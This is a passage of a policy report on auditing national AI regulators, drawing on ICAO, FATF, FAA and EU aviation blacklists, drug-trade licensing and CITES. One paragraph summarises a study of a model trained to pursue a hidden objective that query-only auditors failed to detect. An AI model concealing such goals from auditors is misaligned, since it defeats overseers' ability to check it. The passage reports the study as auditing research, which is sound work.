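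Neither study can show that audits save lives, because both compare states that differ in many other ways. A well-run country may have better inspectors and also better airports, newer aircraft and less corruption. Deaths are also a noisy measure. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387, because one crash killed 260 people. A stronger study would follow the same states as their scores changed, but most states have so few fatal accidents that it might need decades of data.

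ICAO's evidence is a chart that compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number expected at the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999. The actual number is much lower in recent years. ICAO credits the audits together with better technology and other measures, and the chart can't separate their effects. A low score is probably a useful warning, but the evidence is too weak to say that a state scoring 85 is safer than one scoring 80.

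### How FATF judges results

An aviation regulator's failures may eventually show up in a crash. Money laundering can go on for years without anyone outside noticing, so an auditor has much less to measure. AI is closer to money laundering in this respect, because a dangerous capability may stay hidden until someone uses it.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 created in 1989, sets the international standard against money laundering. It published 40 recommendations in 1990, and later revisions extended them to the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, most through regional bodies modelled on FATF. Many of the recommendations are broad. For example, one requires countries to ensure that bank secrecy laws don't block the other recommendations, but each country writes its own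 rules for doing so.

FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations done by officials from other member governments. A team usually includes specialists in law, financial supervision and police work. It reads the country's laws, spends about two weeks there interviewing officials and bankers, and drafts a report. All the members debate the draft at a plenary meeting and adopt it by consensus, and FATF then publishes it. Poor results can put a country on FATF's grey or black list.

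The assessors give two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, they rate the country's laws and institutions against each of the 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". For effectiveness, they rate 11 "immediate outcomes" from "high" to "low". For example, one recommendation requires a country to make money laundering a crime, which it can do by passing a statute. One of the outcomes is that the authorities investigate launderers and courts punish them, and to rate it, assessors want to see the number of prosecutions, the sentences and some case files.

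FATF's 2022 review of its own system found that countries' technical compliance had risen from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent. But 97 percent of the 120 countries assessed had low or moderate effectiveness ratings for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. About half had the laws they needed to find out who really owned a company, but only around one in ten did this effectively.

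Part of the gap comes from FATF's procedures. During that round of evaluations, a country that passed a missing law could ask for a better technical rating within a year or two, but it usually had to wait for its next evaluation to improve an effectiveness rating. Effectiveness ratings therefore lag behind any real improvement, but that lag can't plausibly explain a result as lopsided as 97 percent.

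Peer assessors bring practical experience and take ideas home. Having a plenary adopt the assessments is more of a problem, because governments that will be assessed themselves have a reason to go easy on one another. ICAO's findings don't need a vote of its members, but its yes-or-no questions leave less room for judging whether a system works as a whole.

### Paper compliance

A state with paper compliance has the right laws, agencies and manuals but does little with them. ICAO's figures can be used as a rough test for this, because its first five elements cover what a state must set up and the last three what it does afterwards. Between 2014 and 2024, average scores worldwide rose by 9.6 points on the first five and 3.7 on the last three. Western and Central Africa now scores almost as well as Europe on legislation, but only half as well on resolving safety problems.

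According to the regulators' files, about 40 percent of states have no working procedure for taking stronger action, such as fines or suspensions, when an airline fails to fix a known fault. Just under half have no full process for supervising the people and companies to whom they delegate safety checks, a weakness that the Boeing 737 MAX made notorious. Of the states that have adopted regulations from elsewhere, 35 percent have no comprehensive process for keeping them up to date.

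An auditor who suspects that a government complies only on paper can ask for the records of the last five serious faults its inspectors found and check what was done about each one. It is a bad sign if inspectors found no serious faults, or if no case went further than a warning letter. In 2026 ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether airlines and other companies use their documented safety processes, and whether the regulator has checked.

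The gap could mean that a state is a haven or that it has lost its inspectors to airlines that pay better. According to ICAO, 45 percent of states don't ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff. Auditors have to examine the budget and pay scales before anyone can decide whether a state needs help or penalties.

### An audit of an AI regulator

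No international body audits AI regulators as of December 2026, and nobody has tried out a method for doing so. Trager and colleagues suggest that jurisdictional certification should include an assessment of defined outcomes, like FATF's. A workable audit might combine those with ICAO's standard questions and cover five areas:

| Area | What the state can show on paper | What would count as proof |
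|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | A statute that lets the regulator demand documents, test models and stop a release | A case in which a developer objected and had to comply |
| Technical staff | Job descriptions and a training programme | Staff find a flaw that auditors planted in a test model |
| Access to developers | A right to examine models before release and during internal deployment | Visit records, and the delay between each request and access |
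| Incident handling | A reporting duty with a deadline | The share of known incidents that developers reported on time |
| Past enforcement | Penalties in the statute | Repeated tests, delayed releases and fines that companies paid |

A government can do well in one of these areas and badly in another. In its first years, the UK's AI Security Institute built one of the strongest government testing teams in the world but depended on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it would have scored well on staff and badly on legal powers. A new regulator with a strong statute and three employees would have the opposite problem.

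Medical laboratories already accept a test similar to planting a flaw. They receive samples whose contents the organiser knows, and have to report what they find. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a comparable test in AI for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model and could not see its weights or training data, failed. An audit should therefore assess both the evaluators and their access to models, since good evaluators may miss a great deal if a developer only lets them send questions.

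To assess how a government handles incidents, auditors could compile a list of incidents from news reports, researchers and company statements, then check when the regulator learned of each one. The EU's AI Office would have scored lower for the OpenAI incident if, as Benifei complained, the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The developer or an exemption in the law might be at fault, but other states would want to know either way.

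Past enforcement is the hardest area to judge. An aviation authority may supervise dozens of airlines and carry out thousands of inspections, so it would look suspicious if it had never issued a penalty. But an AI regulator may have only one or two frontier developers to supervise, and several years without a fine could mean that they behaved well. Auditors would have to look at smaller decisions, such as whether the regulator ever asked a company to repeat a test or made one correct its safety report. A new regulator would have almost no record, so its certificate should probably be provisional.

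An average score would be misleading. Suppose the audit covers five areas with 20 questions each. A regulator with full marks in four areas and none in enforcement would score 80 percent, well above the world average in aviation. A treaty could instead require a minimum score in every area, so that good written procedures could not make up for a failure to enforce them.

AI auditors would also need to check countries more often than ICAO does. Very few countries have a frontier developer, so auditors could visit those countries every year and check the rest less often. Between visits, they could use something like ICAO's mandatory information requests, which require a state to answer questions about its oversight. If the state doesn't answer fully and on time, ICAO can record a finding or even a Significant Safety Concern.

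### Keeping secrets from the auditors

Governments with leading AI companies will worry that audits could expose valuable information. An auditor might learn how a developer trains its models and tell a rival, or hackers might steal the information from the audit body. Several states reportedly used their access to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, to acquire technology, so the worry has some basis.

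Trager and colleagues would place the domestic regulator between the auditors and the developer. Without seeing any weights or training code, the auditors could count the regulator's staff, read its procedures and check whether it enforced its decisions.

But the same barrier could hide a regulator's poor work. An auditor who read only the FAA's procedures would not have noticed its failures over the 737 MAX. To judge a regulator properly, auditors need to read some of its files on individual AI models, and those files will contain secrets.

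To limit what information leaves the regulator's offices, the auditors could choose a few past cases at random after they arrive, read them in a secure room there, and take away only their conclusions. The Chemical Weapons Convention has comparable rules, known as managed access, for inspections at short notice. The host can remove sensitive papers and cover equipment, but must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. It can also reject individual inspectors in advance, which might make an American audit of China's regulator, or the reverse, a little easier to accept. No member has requested one of the Convention's challenge inspections, so nobody knows how well these rules would work between rivals.

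The IAEA faced a related problem when governments offered it secret intelligence about other states' nuclear programmes. It had staff sign confidentiality agreements, let only a few people see the material, and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues think similar measures would help an AI body, but they still expect leading states to hold some information back.

Publishing audit results can also create security risks. A report that a regulator had failed to notice weak security at an AI company would show thieves which company to target. ICAO audits airport and airline security separately from safety. Its *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* describes how the ICAO Assembly asked the Council to consider limited disclosure of the security results, so that states would know about unresolved problems without sensitive details becoming public. AI auditors could likewise publish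 a score for each area, tell all treaty members about serious failures, and give the technical details only to the state concerned until it had fixed the problems. Other members would then have to act on warnings they couldn't fully check.

### States without enough inspectors

Most countries have no frontier developer and could not justify a full testing team. If an evaluation takes 20 people six weeks, a country with one model to test each year would need its team for only those six weeks. Seven such countries could share one team and keep it busy for 42 weeks a year.

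ICAO leaves out audit questions that don't apply to a state, and an AI audit could do the same. A country without AI developers or large data centres might only have to show that it had a suitable law, an office to receive incident reports and a way to notice if developers or large data centres appeared. Countries that host a few large data centres for foreign customers would be the difficult cases, because they would need technical skill but have little domestic industry to recruit from.

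In aviation, groups of countries share inspectors through regional bodies, such as the East African Community's safety agency and the Pacific Aviation Safety Office. Larger states also lend experts. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, while France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. But a state that delegates inspections remains responsible for safety, and ICAO warns that such a state still needs enough of its own staff to work with the regional body and use its reports.

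Trager and colleagues propose that the international AI body monitor companies for states that have no inspectors of their own. Each state would still impose the penalties. The state would save the cost of building a testing team, keeping its methods current and protecting the data, and its companies could enter foreign markets sooner. Outside inspectors may also be more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared them to a lift company's inspectors, whose certificate people trust more than one from the building's owner.

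The proposal has a conflict of interest, because an organisation that inspects a state's companies and then certifies the state is judging its own inspections. Trager and colleagues note that certifying such states might cost less, but a separate team would still need to check the inspections. ICAO has a separate, voluntary programme for assessing regional aviation bodies, which pay for their own assessments. In October 2024, it completed the first assessment under the programme's current form, which covered the East African agency. For AI, such assessments should probably be compulsory, because one weak inspection team could undermine the certificates of every state that relied on it.

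## Making market access depend on compliance

Under conditional market access, a state admits goods, services or companies only if the product or its home state meets the standard. The United States and the European Union both do this in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments but can't ground aircraft, so a poorly rated government's airlines lose business only when other states restrict their flights.

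### How the United States rates foreign regulators

The FAA has assessed other countries' aviation authorities since 1992. The legal basis for these assessments is Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, which requires a scheduled airline to get permission from every state it flies to. American air transport agreements also usually let either country restrict the other's airlines if the other does not maintain ICAO's safety standards.

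The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes the procedure. The FAA checks the authority that supervises a foreign airline before the airline can start flying to the United States, or before an American airline can sell seats on its flights under the American airline's own code (a codeshare). A team of inspectors and a lawyer typically spends a week at the authority, using a checklist based on the same eight critical elements as ICAO's audits. The country gets Category 1 only if it meets the standards for all eight, and Category 2 if it fails on any of them, so good legislation can't make up for poor inspections.

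Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any, and those that don't yet fly there can't start. US airlines can't put their codes on flights operated by the country's airlines. The rating doesn't affect the country's domestic flights or its flights to other countries.

The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) made the freeze on a country's flights start earlier. The FAA now limits flights to current levels as soon as it notifies the country's aviation authority of a reassessment, and it stops accepting that authority's approvals under any bilateral safety agreement. Governments therefore gain less by delaying the process.

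In the early 1990s, two-thirds of the authorities that the FAA assessed had deficiencies. By 2022, 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA presents as evidence that the programme works. This comparison makes the programme look more successful than it is, because countries that fail and give up on the American market are eventually left out. The FAA removes a country from the list after two years without flights, codeshares or much contact between the two authorities.

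The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Bangladesh, Russia and Venezuela in Category 2 as of April that year. Six Eastern Caribbean states that share one aviation authority are also in Category 2, so a single failure restricts the airlines of all six.

### Mexico loses its rating

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021 and downgraded the country on 25 May 2021, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021). It found deficiencies in 28 areas, including staff training, inspection procedures and pay. Pulse News Mexico's *Mexican Airlines Have Lost 5 Billion Pesos Due to FAA Downgrade* (2022) reports that the Mexican authority expected to fix them within four months.

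Mexico took almost 28 months to regain its Category 1 rating. At one point, Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety* counted seven FAA reviews since the downgrade and reported that Mexico had just failed a technical review. An audit in June 2023 left three minor concerns, one of them about medical exams for aviation workers. A week later, the Mexican authority announced that it would temporarily accept expired medical exams (Madry, 2023). The FAA had repeatedly sent experts to help, and it restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023 (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023).

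Estimates of what the downgrade cost Mexican airlines are rough. One consultant said their share of passengers between Mexico and the United States fell from one in three before the downgrade to one in four in early 2022. With their old share, they would have carried 700,000 more people that quarter. At an average fare of $275, he put the lost revenue at close to $200 million. Another analyst, also cited by Pulse News Mexico, estimated $242 million for the whole first year. A tourism council's study put the loss at $460 million by August 2022, according to Aviación al Día (2022). By June 2023, the head of the airlines' trade chamber claimed more than $1 billion, though she had an interest in a high figure. These estimates depend on what Mexican airlines would have earned without the downgrade, which is uncertain because American airlines were adding flights again after the pandemic and might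 have won back some passengers anyway.

The downgrade punished airlines for their regulator's failings. Aeromexico couldn't use newly delivered aircraft on American routes, and Volaris had to postpone opening new ones. This was hard on any safe airline, but it gave companies with political influence a reason to want better inspectors.

American carriers gained the passengers that Mexican airlines lost, so the country imposing the restriction partly benefited from it. An AI treaty would create the same temptation to restrict access, because a state that refused a foreign model would protect its own developers.

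### A market Thailand no longer used

In late 2015, the FAA downgraded Thailand from Category 1, where it had been since 1997. Thai Airways, the only Thai airline with suitable aircraft, had ended its last American route that October, according to Business Travel News' *FAA*. The route had been losing money.

Thailand stayed in Category 2 for more than nine years. The FAA began a reassessment in November 2024 and made 36 findings. The Thai authority had resolved them all by 12 March 2025, and Thailand regained Category 1 on 22 April, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). Thai Airways told the news service ch-aviation that it had no immediate plans to resume flights to the United States.

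Thailand dealt faster with a problem that affected busier routes. ICAO issued a Significant Safety Concern about Thailand's oversight in 2015, and Japan, South Korea and China then restricted new Thai flights. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017. The comparison is loose because the two assessments covered different things, but it fits the relocation test, in which closing a market has little effect on a firm that earns nothing there. A downgrade can also affect access to other markets. *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (The Pattaya News, 2025) reports that the upgrade also opened the way for more flights to countries such as South Korea.

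### The European blacklist

The EU Air Safety List, first published in 2006, is harsher because a full ban also ends existing flights. The European Commission decides which airlines to list after advice from a committee that normally meets two or three times a year. The Commission can ban one airline or every airline that a country has certified.

After the June 2026 update, 154 airlines were on the list, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). The Commission had banned 126 of them because it considered oversight in their 16 home countries inadequate. Another 22 were Russian, and the remaining six, including Iraqi Airways, were banned for their own deficiencies. In the same update, the Commission removed all Kyrgyz airlines in recognition of progress over the past 20 years, according to its *Commission updates EU Air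 Safety List* (2026).

The option to ban a single company would be useful for AI. One developer may ignore a competent regulator, and banning the whole country would unfairly punish the country's other developers. But the Kyrgyz case suggests that even a complete ban can take many years to work if a government lacks inspectors or its airlines do little business in the market that bans them.

### Grey and black lists for money laundering

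FATF, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering, updates two lists three times a year. It puts high-risk countries on its black list and calls on other governments to require extra checks or countermeasures. Iran and North Korea have been on it for years, and FATF added Myanmar in October 2022. The grey list covers countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to a plan for fixing them.

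A country can qualify for the grey list in four ways, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025). Two of them are:

- poor ratings on at least 15 of the 40 recommendations;
- low effectiveness on at least six of the 11 outcomes.

The government usually has a year or more to improve before FATF lists it publicly. To leave the list, it must complete all or nearly all of its plan, and inspectors must confirm the changes on site.

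The EU puts most countries on FATF's grey list on its own high-risk list too, which requires European banks to apply enhanced checks to customers from those countries. A bank may then decide that a small customer in Nepal isn't worth the paperwork. Much of the effect of grey-listing comes from decisions like this one. FATF itself doesn't ask banks to apply enhanced checks to these customers, and it has no power to cut off anyone's money.

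### How much does grey-listing cost?

The best-known estimate, from a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, is that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after grey-listing. They studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and used lasso, a machine-learning method, to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for.

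Other researchers found smaller effects or none. Matthew Collin and colleagues (2016) counted messages on SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments, and found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments but sent no fewer. Julia Morse examined 39 countries, ten of them listed, and estimated an effect of about 15 or 16 percent on cross-border bank liabilities. When Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) applied her model to a wider set of countries, the effect disappeared. An earlier study of 126 countries also found no stigma from listing.

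A later study followed 177 countries from 2000 to 2020 and split those years into four periods, because FATF had changed how it described listed countries. The study found fewer signs of harm in financial markets from 2016, when FATF listed only countries that had agreed to a plan. But foreign aid and World Bank loans tended to fall when FATF listed a country and again after it left the list, although aid often rose while the country carried out its reforms.

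These studies disagree partly because they use different countries and measure different flows. In all of them, it is also hard to isolate the effect of listing, because FATF lists countries with weak courts and poor supervision, which would put off investors anyway. The 177-country results are therefore only correlations. Croatia's credit rating rose a few months after FATF listed it in 2023, so the IMF average is a poor guide for a fairly rich country inside the EU. It may be a better guide for a country that relies on a few foreign banks.

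Governments seem to take listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) seriously, whatever its actual economic cost. FATF listed 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, and all of them had reformed enough to be removed by October 2006. Iceland and Malta later got off the grey list after about a year. Finance ministers may be responding more to the fear of losing investment than to actual losses. A treaty could benefit from the same fear, at least until governments learned that listing did little harm.

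### Poorer countries and political targets

Critics complain that these lists mainly affect poor countries. In the SWIFT study, countries with a GDP per person below $20,000 were grey-listed at rates of up to 40 percent. When the Basel Institute on Governance examined the list, more than half the countries on it were in sub-Saharan Africa. Poor countries have fewer inspectors and prosecutors, so they do badly in evaluations, even though little of the world's dirty money may pass through their banks.

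In October 2024, FATF shifted its focus to high-income countries and financial centres above $10 billion. The least developed countries now usually escape review or get more time. The share of African countries on the grey list has since fallen somewhat. In a May 2026 notice, the Hong Kong Security Bureau (2026) named 18 grey-listed places whose progress FATF had recently reviewed. Seven were in sub-Saharan Africa, and the others included Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands.

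Some evidence supports the charge of political bias. The EU exempts its own members from its high-risk list, so Croatia's grey-listing did not trigger the extra checks that European banks must apply to a listed country outside the bloc. In aviation, according to ch-aviation, the FAA used the political term "Venezuelan regime" when it announced Venezuela's downgrade in 2019, even though the finding was about safety inspectors.

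Russia is a less clear case, because the FAA's finding was probably sound but its timing was convenient. The FAA (2022) downgraded Russia two months after the invasion of Ukraine, when Russian airlines had already lost access to American airspace. But Russia had also registered leased foreign aircraft that were still on other countries' registers, and ICAO later issued a Significant Safety Concern about Russia's oversight.

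An AI treaty could reduce these suspicions by having an international body judge compliance using published questions, while states apply consequences fixed in advance. Poor countries without a frontier developer could get longer deadlines and help hiring staff. Dealing fairly with powerful states would be harder. After the 737 MAX crashes, other regulators grounded the aircraft, but none banned American airlines because of the FAA's failures.

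### Do treaties about trade work better?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice they found that might make the other treaties more effective.

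Trager and colleagues cite this as evidence that agreements are most likely to work when their enforcement provisions are linked to trade and finance law. The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because tariff agreements and an AI safety treaty differ in more than their enforcement. Members of a treaty that lowers tariffs can profit from obeying it, whereas an AI safety treaty would ask governments to restrict valuable companies and would use trade as a punishment.

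Avoided disasters are also much harder to count than exports, so a successful safety treaty might look like a failure. Governments choose which treaties to join, and they often pick ones that require what they already planned to do. The review does give reason to doubt a treaty with no enforcement, but it doesn't show how large a penalty should be or whether closing AI markets would work.

### What could an AI treaty bar?

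Trager and colleagues want certified states to admit AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain is certified too. States could apply such a rule at several points:

| What a state bars | Who applies the bar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to businesses | Market regulator, by fining sellers and buyers | Resale through another country |
| Online access | Internet providers, app stores and payment companies | Users who disguise their location |
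| Cloud contracts | Data-centre operators, by refusing uncertified models or their developers | Operators outside the treaty |
| Public procurement | Government purchasing offices | Covers only what the state itself buys |
| Products made with uncertified models | Customs officers and importers | Usually no visible trace in the product |

Public procurement is the easiest place to start, because a government can change its own purchasing rules quickly. In February 2025, for example, Australia banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices. Cloud contracts probably give governments more influence over frontier developers, since even a company with few foreign customers may need to rent foreign chips.

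Products made with uncertified models would be the hardest to control. A car company could use such a model to write its braking software, and nobody inspecting the car could tell. Trager and colleagues point to certified timber, which auditors trace through each company that handles it. The United States has gone further with goods from China's Xinjiang region. Since 2022 it has presumed that they involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. If states applied that presumption to AI, importers of almost anything containing software would need records from all their suppliers. It would be more practical to cover only products that run an uncertified model, such as a household robot, and leave out those that a model helped to design.

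States could also copy the American freeze and let a noncompliant country's developers keep selling existing models but not new ones. Frontier models go out of date within months, so the freeze would become an exclusion fairly quickly, but the government would have a little time to respond first. Models approved by a poor regulator would stay on sale, so members would need to be able to withdraw any that looked dangerous. If a country took as long as Mexico did to correct its problems, the freeze would also last through several generations of models.

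A threat to close markets is only credible if governments carry it out. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that each state must write them into its own law. A government that wanted to spare a friendly country would then have to change the law or risk its own certificate. But if a country with a large market left the treaty, others might follow, because their companies would be giving up trade that competitors kept.

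A threat to restrict market access works best when the exporting country needs the sales more than its customers need the product. Americans could easily fly to Cancún on an American airline when Mexican airlines couldn't add flights. European companies would find it harder to replace American frontier models, and a ban could cost them more than it cost the developers.

### Models that market bans can't reach

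Market access conditions would do little to control internal deployment, military use or copied open-weight models. Internal deployment involves no sale to block, so states would have to threaten to block the developer's other products, or refuse certification to a country whose regulator doesn't inspect internal use. Neither threat would have much effect on a company that kept all its models for internal use and had enough money from investors or its government.

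Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as the military or intelligence. The EU AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. An army has no foreign customers for its own models, so losing market access would not affect it, and few governments would join a treaty that opened their weapons programmes to inspection. But with this exemption, a government could easily avoid the standard by moving a commercial project into its defence ministry and keeping the same staff and chips.

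Shutting a company out of a market does not stop people there from using its open-weight models. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its R1 model and run them on their own hardware or a rented server. A foreign state's best chance is to deter publication by threatening the developer's other business, but some developers do little business abroad.

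### Would trade law allow it?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to favour one member's goods or services over another's. A rule that admits AI only from certified countries would appear to break that promise, so a state would need an exception. Aviation has largely avoided this problem because the WTO's services agreement, GATS, excludes air traffic rights, but GATS has no similar exclusion for AI.

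Both GATS and the WTO's agreement on goods, GATT, let members take measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided the measures don't discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised trade barriers. To judge necessity, WTO judges consider the importance of the measure's aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think AI restrictions based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they reduced risk. A country challenging the restrictions could argue that they don't cover internal use or open-weight models, and that testing individual models would restrict trade less than refusing all AI from one country.

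The closest precedent is a dispute about shrimp. The United States refused wild shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and four Asian countries complained to the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of protecting turtles but ruled that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. The United States had expected other governments to adopt essentially its own programme, had negotiated seriously with only some of them, and had turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when it was caught with turtle-safe equipment. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme.

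An AI treaty could likewise accept different laws that worked equally well and offer every country a fair chance to qualify. It might also have to let a careful developer in an uncertified country apply on its own. That would be fairer to the developer, but it would remove some of the pressure on its government, and foreign evaluators would have to do the work the home regulator had neglected.

A member would also have to treat its own companies the same way. When Antigua challenged American restrictions on online gambling, the Appellate Body accepted in 2005 that the restrictions protected public morals. But the United States lost on one point because it could not show that the restrictions applied equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. A government that barred uncertified foreign models while exempting a domestic developer would have the same difficulty.

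The security exceptions let a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in particular situations, such as those involving arms supplies, nuclear materials, war or other emergencies in international relations. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges can check whether such a situation exists. A permanent certification scheme for commercial chatbots would fit these exceptions poorly.

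The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade is more useful for physical products. It allows safety requirements that are no more restrictive than necessary and favours those based on international standards, so a standard agreed through a treaty would help. It doesn't cover services, though, and access to a model over the internet is probably a service. The WTO's services agreement, GATS, lets a member recognise some countries' certificates if it gives others an adequate opportunity to negotiate the same recognition. States have the most freedom in government purchasing, because the main duties of equal treatment don't apply to it unless a state has accepted separate procurement commitments.

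A country that lost an AI case at the WTO could block the ruling for years by appealing it, because the Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019. A state thinking of closing its market may worry more about retaliation than litigation. A large country could respond by holding up unrelated imports, as China reportedly did with Airbus jets during the C919 review.

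## Licensing trade in controlled goods

A trade licence lets governments decide on one shipment at a time, whereas closing a market affects every sale from a country, including harmless ones. Licensing is hardest to cheat when both the exporting and importing governments have to approve each shipment. Governments built a system like this for medical narcotics a century ago. For AI, chips are the obvious thing to license. The United States has licensed chip exports since October 2022, but it does not require the importing government's approval.

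### How two governments control a shipment of morphine

In the early 1920s, European factories made far more morphine and heroin than doctors needed. They legally exported much of it to buyers, some of whom sold it to smugglers. Exporting governments could not reliably tell a hospital supplier from a front company.

Under the 1925 International Opium Convention, a buyer had to obtain an import certificate from its own government, naming the drug and the quantity. The seller's government could authorise the export only after the seller presented this certificate. The convention also created an international board to collect trade statistics.

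Nothing in that system stopped a careless government from certifying ten times what its hospitals could use, so a 1931 convention added ceilings. Each government estimates its medical and scientific needs for the year, and an international body reviews the figure. If a government sends no estimate, the body makes one for it. Under the 1931 convention, this applied even to countries that had not joined. The Single Convention of 1961 merged the older treaties, and the International Narcotics Control Board, made up of 13 independent experts, now runs the system. Later treaties, including the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, also license imports and exports.

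Suppose Country B estimates that it will need 100 kg of morphine this year (the quantities here are invented). A supplier there orders 20 kg from a manufacturer in Country A. B certifies the import and A authorises the export. One copy of A's authorisation travels with the shipment, and A sends another directly to B's government. When the morphine arrives, B's officials write the amount received on the authorisation and return it to A. If they write 14 kg, both governments know that 6 kg disappeared on the way and which carriers to question.

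The paperwork also exposes other kinds of diversion:

- If a trafficker forges B's import certificate, B's officials receive a copy of an authorisation for a shipment they never approved.
- If the supplier places orders in several countries, no single exporter sees them all, but the Board does. If other countries have already sent B 85 kg, another 20 would bring the total to 105, so A should refuse until B justifies a higher estimate.
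- If someone steals morphine from B's warehouse after it arrives, the two countries' trade records still match. The theft appears only in B's yearly accounts.

For a country that neither makes nor exports the drug, those accounts follow a simple rule:

missing = opening stock + imports − consumption − closing stock

If country B starts with 10 kg of a drug, imports 95 kg, uses 80 kg and ends with 15 kg, then 10 kg is missing. The calculation depends on B's own figures, so a corrupt ministry could hide the theft by reporting that hospitals used 90 kg. The Board can ask for explanations and, as a last resort, recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with B. It has invoked its powers against only a few states.

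For decades the Board has reported few or no diversions from legal international trade in narcotics. That is a good record, even allowing for theft hidden by both the exporter's and the importer's paperwork. But the illegal trade survived by moving elsewhere. When western European governments tightened their controls around 1930, manufacturers set up in Istanbul because Turkey had not yet joined the treaties. Turkey soon closed those factories, and some of the business moved to Bulgaria. Later, traffickers no longer needed licensed factories because illegal laboratories, supplied by illegal poppy fields, could make the drugs. Advanced chips are much harder to make in secret than heroin, so licensing could work better for them.

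Licensing also burdens honest users. The *Lancet* Commission on palliative care, led by Felicia Knaul (2017), found that countries distributed 298.5 tonnes of morphine-equivalent opioids a year between 2010 and 2013, of which only 0.1 tonne went to low-income countries. Weak health systems and doctors' fear of addiction explain much of this, but cautious estimates and slow permits contribute. Similar paperwork for chip licences could leave universities in poor countries without compute they would use harmlessly.

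### Wildlife permits

CITES, the endangered-species convention, covers more than 40,000 species. For the most threatened, it requires an import permit and an export permit, and it generally bars commercial trade in animals and plants taken from the wild. For most of the others, an export permit is enough. Before issuing an export permit, the exporting state must find that the trade won't endanger the species' survival and that the specimen was obtained legally. Customs officers in the importing country can check that the permit is genuine, but they mostly have to trust the exporting state's findings.

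CITES members report their trade every year, and trading partners' figures often disagree even when nobody has cheated. One country may count the permits it issued while the other counts the goods that arrived. If an exporter gets a permit for 100 crocodile skins and ships 60, the two countries' records will differ by 40 even though no skins are missing. A chip treaty would have to require both sides to count deliveries.

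CITES uses trade penalties much more readily than the drug board does. Its Standing Committee, a group of member governments, can recommend that all members suspend trade in listed species with a country that lacks adequate laws, fails to file reports or ignores earlier recommendations. Members generally follow recommendations to suspend trade.

Mexico faced such a suspension in March 2023. Fishermen in the Gulf of California were using illegal nets to catch totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder fetches very high prices in China. The nets also drown the vaquita, a porpoise of which only about ten remained. CITES judged Mexico's plan for stopping the fishing inadequate and recommended suspending commercial trade with the country in all listed species. This gave Mexican exporters of crocodile leather and tropical timber a reason to want the illegal fishing stopped. Mexico submitted a better plan,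 and CITES lifted the suspension in April, less than three weeks after it began.

Mexico was still trying to recover its American aviation rating at the time, which took almost 28 months. CITES ended its suspension sooner partly because it asked for an adequate plan, while the FAA waited for Mexico's inspectors to do their jobs properly. Illegal fishing continued after the suspension ended. A threat to trade can quickly get a government to produce a document, so an AI treaty should be careful about what it accepts as a reason to lift such a threat.

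### Export-control clubs

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 members and does similar work for conventional arms and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

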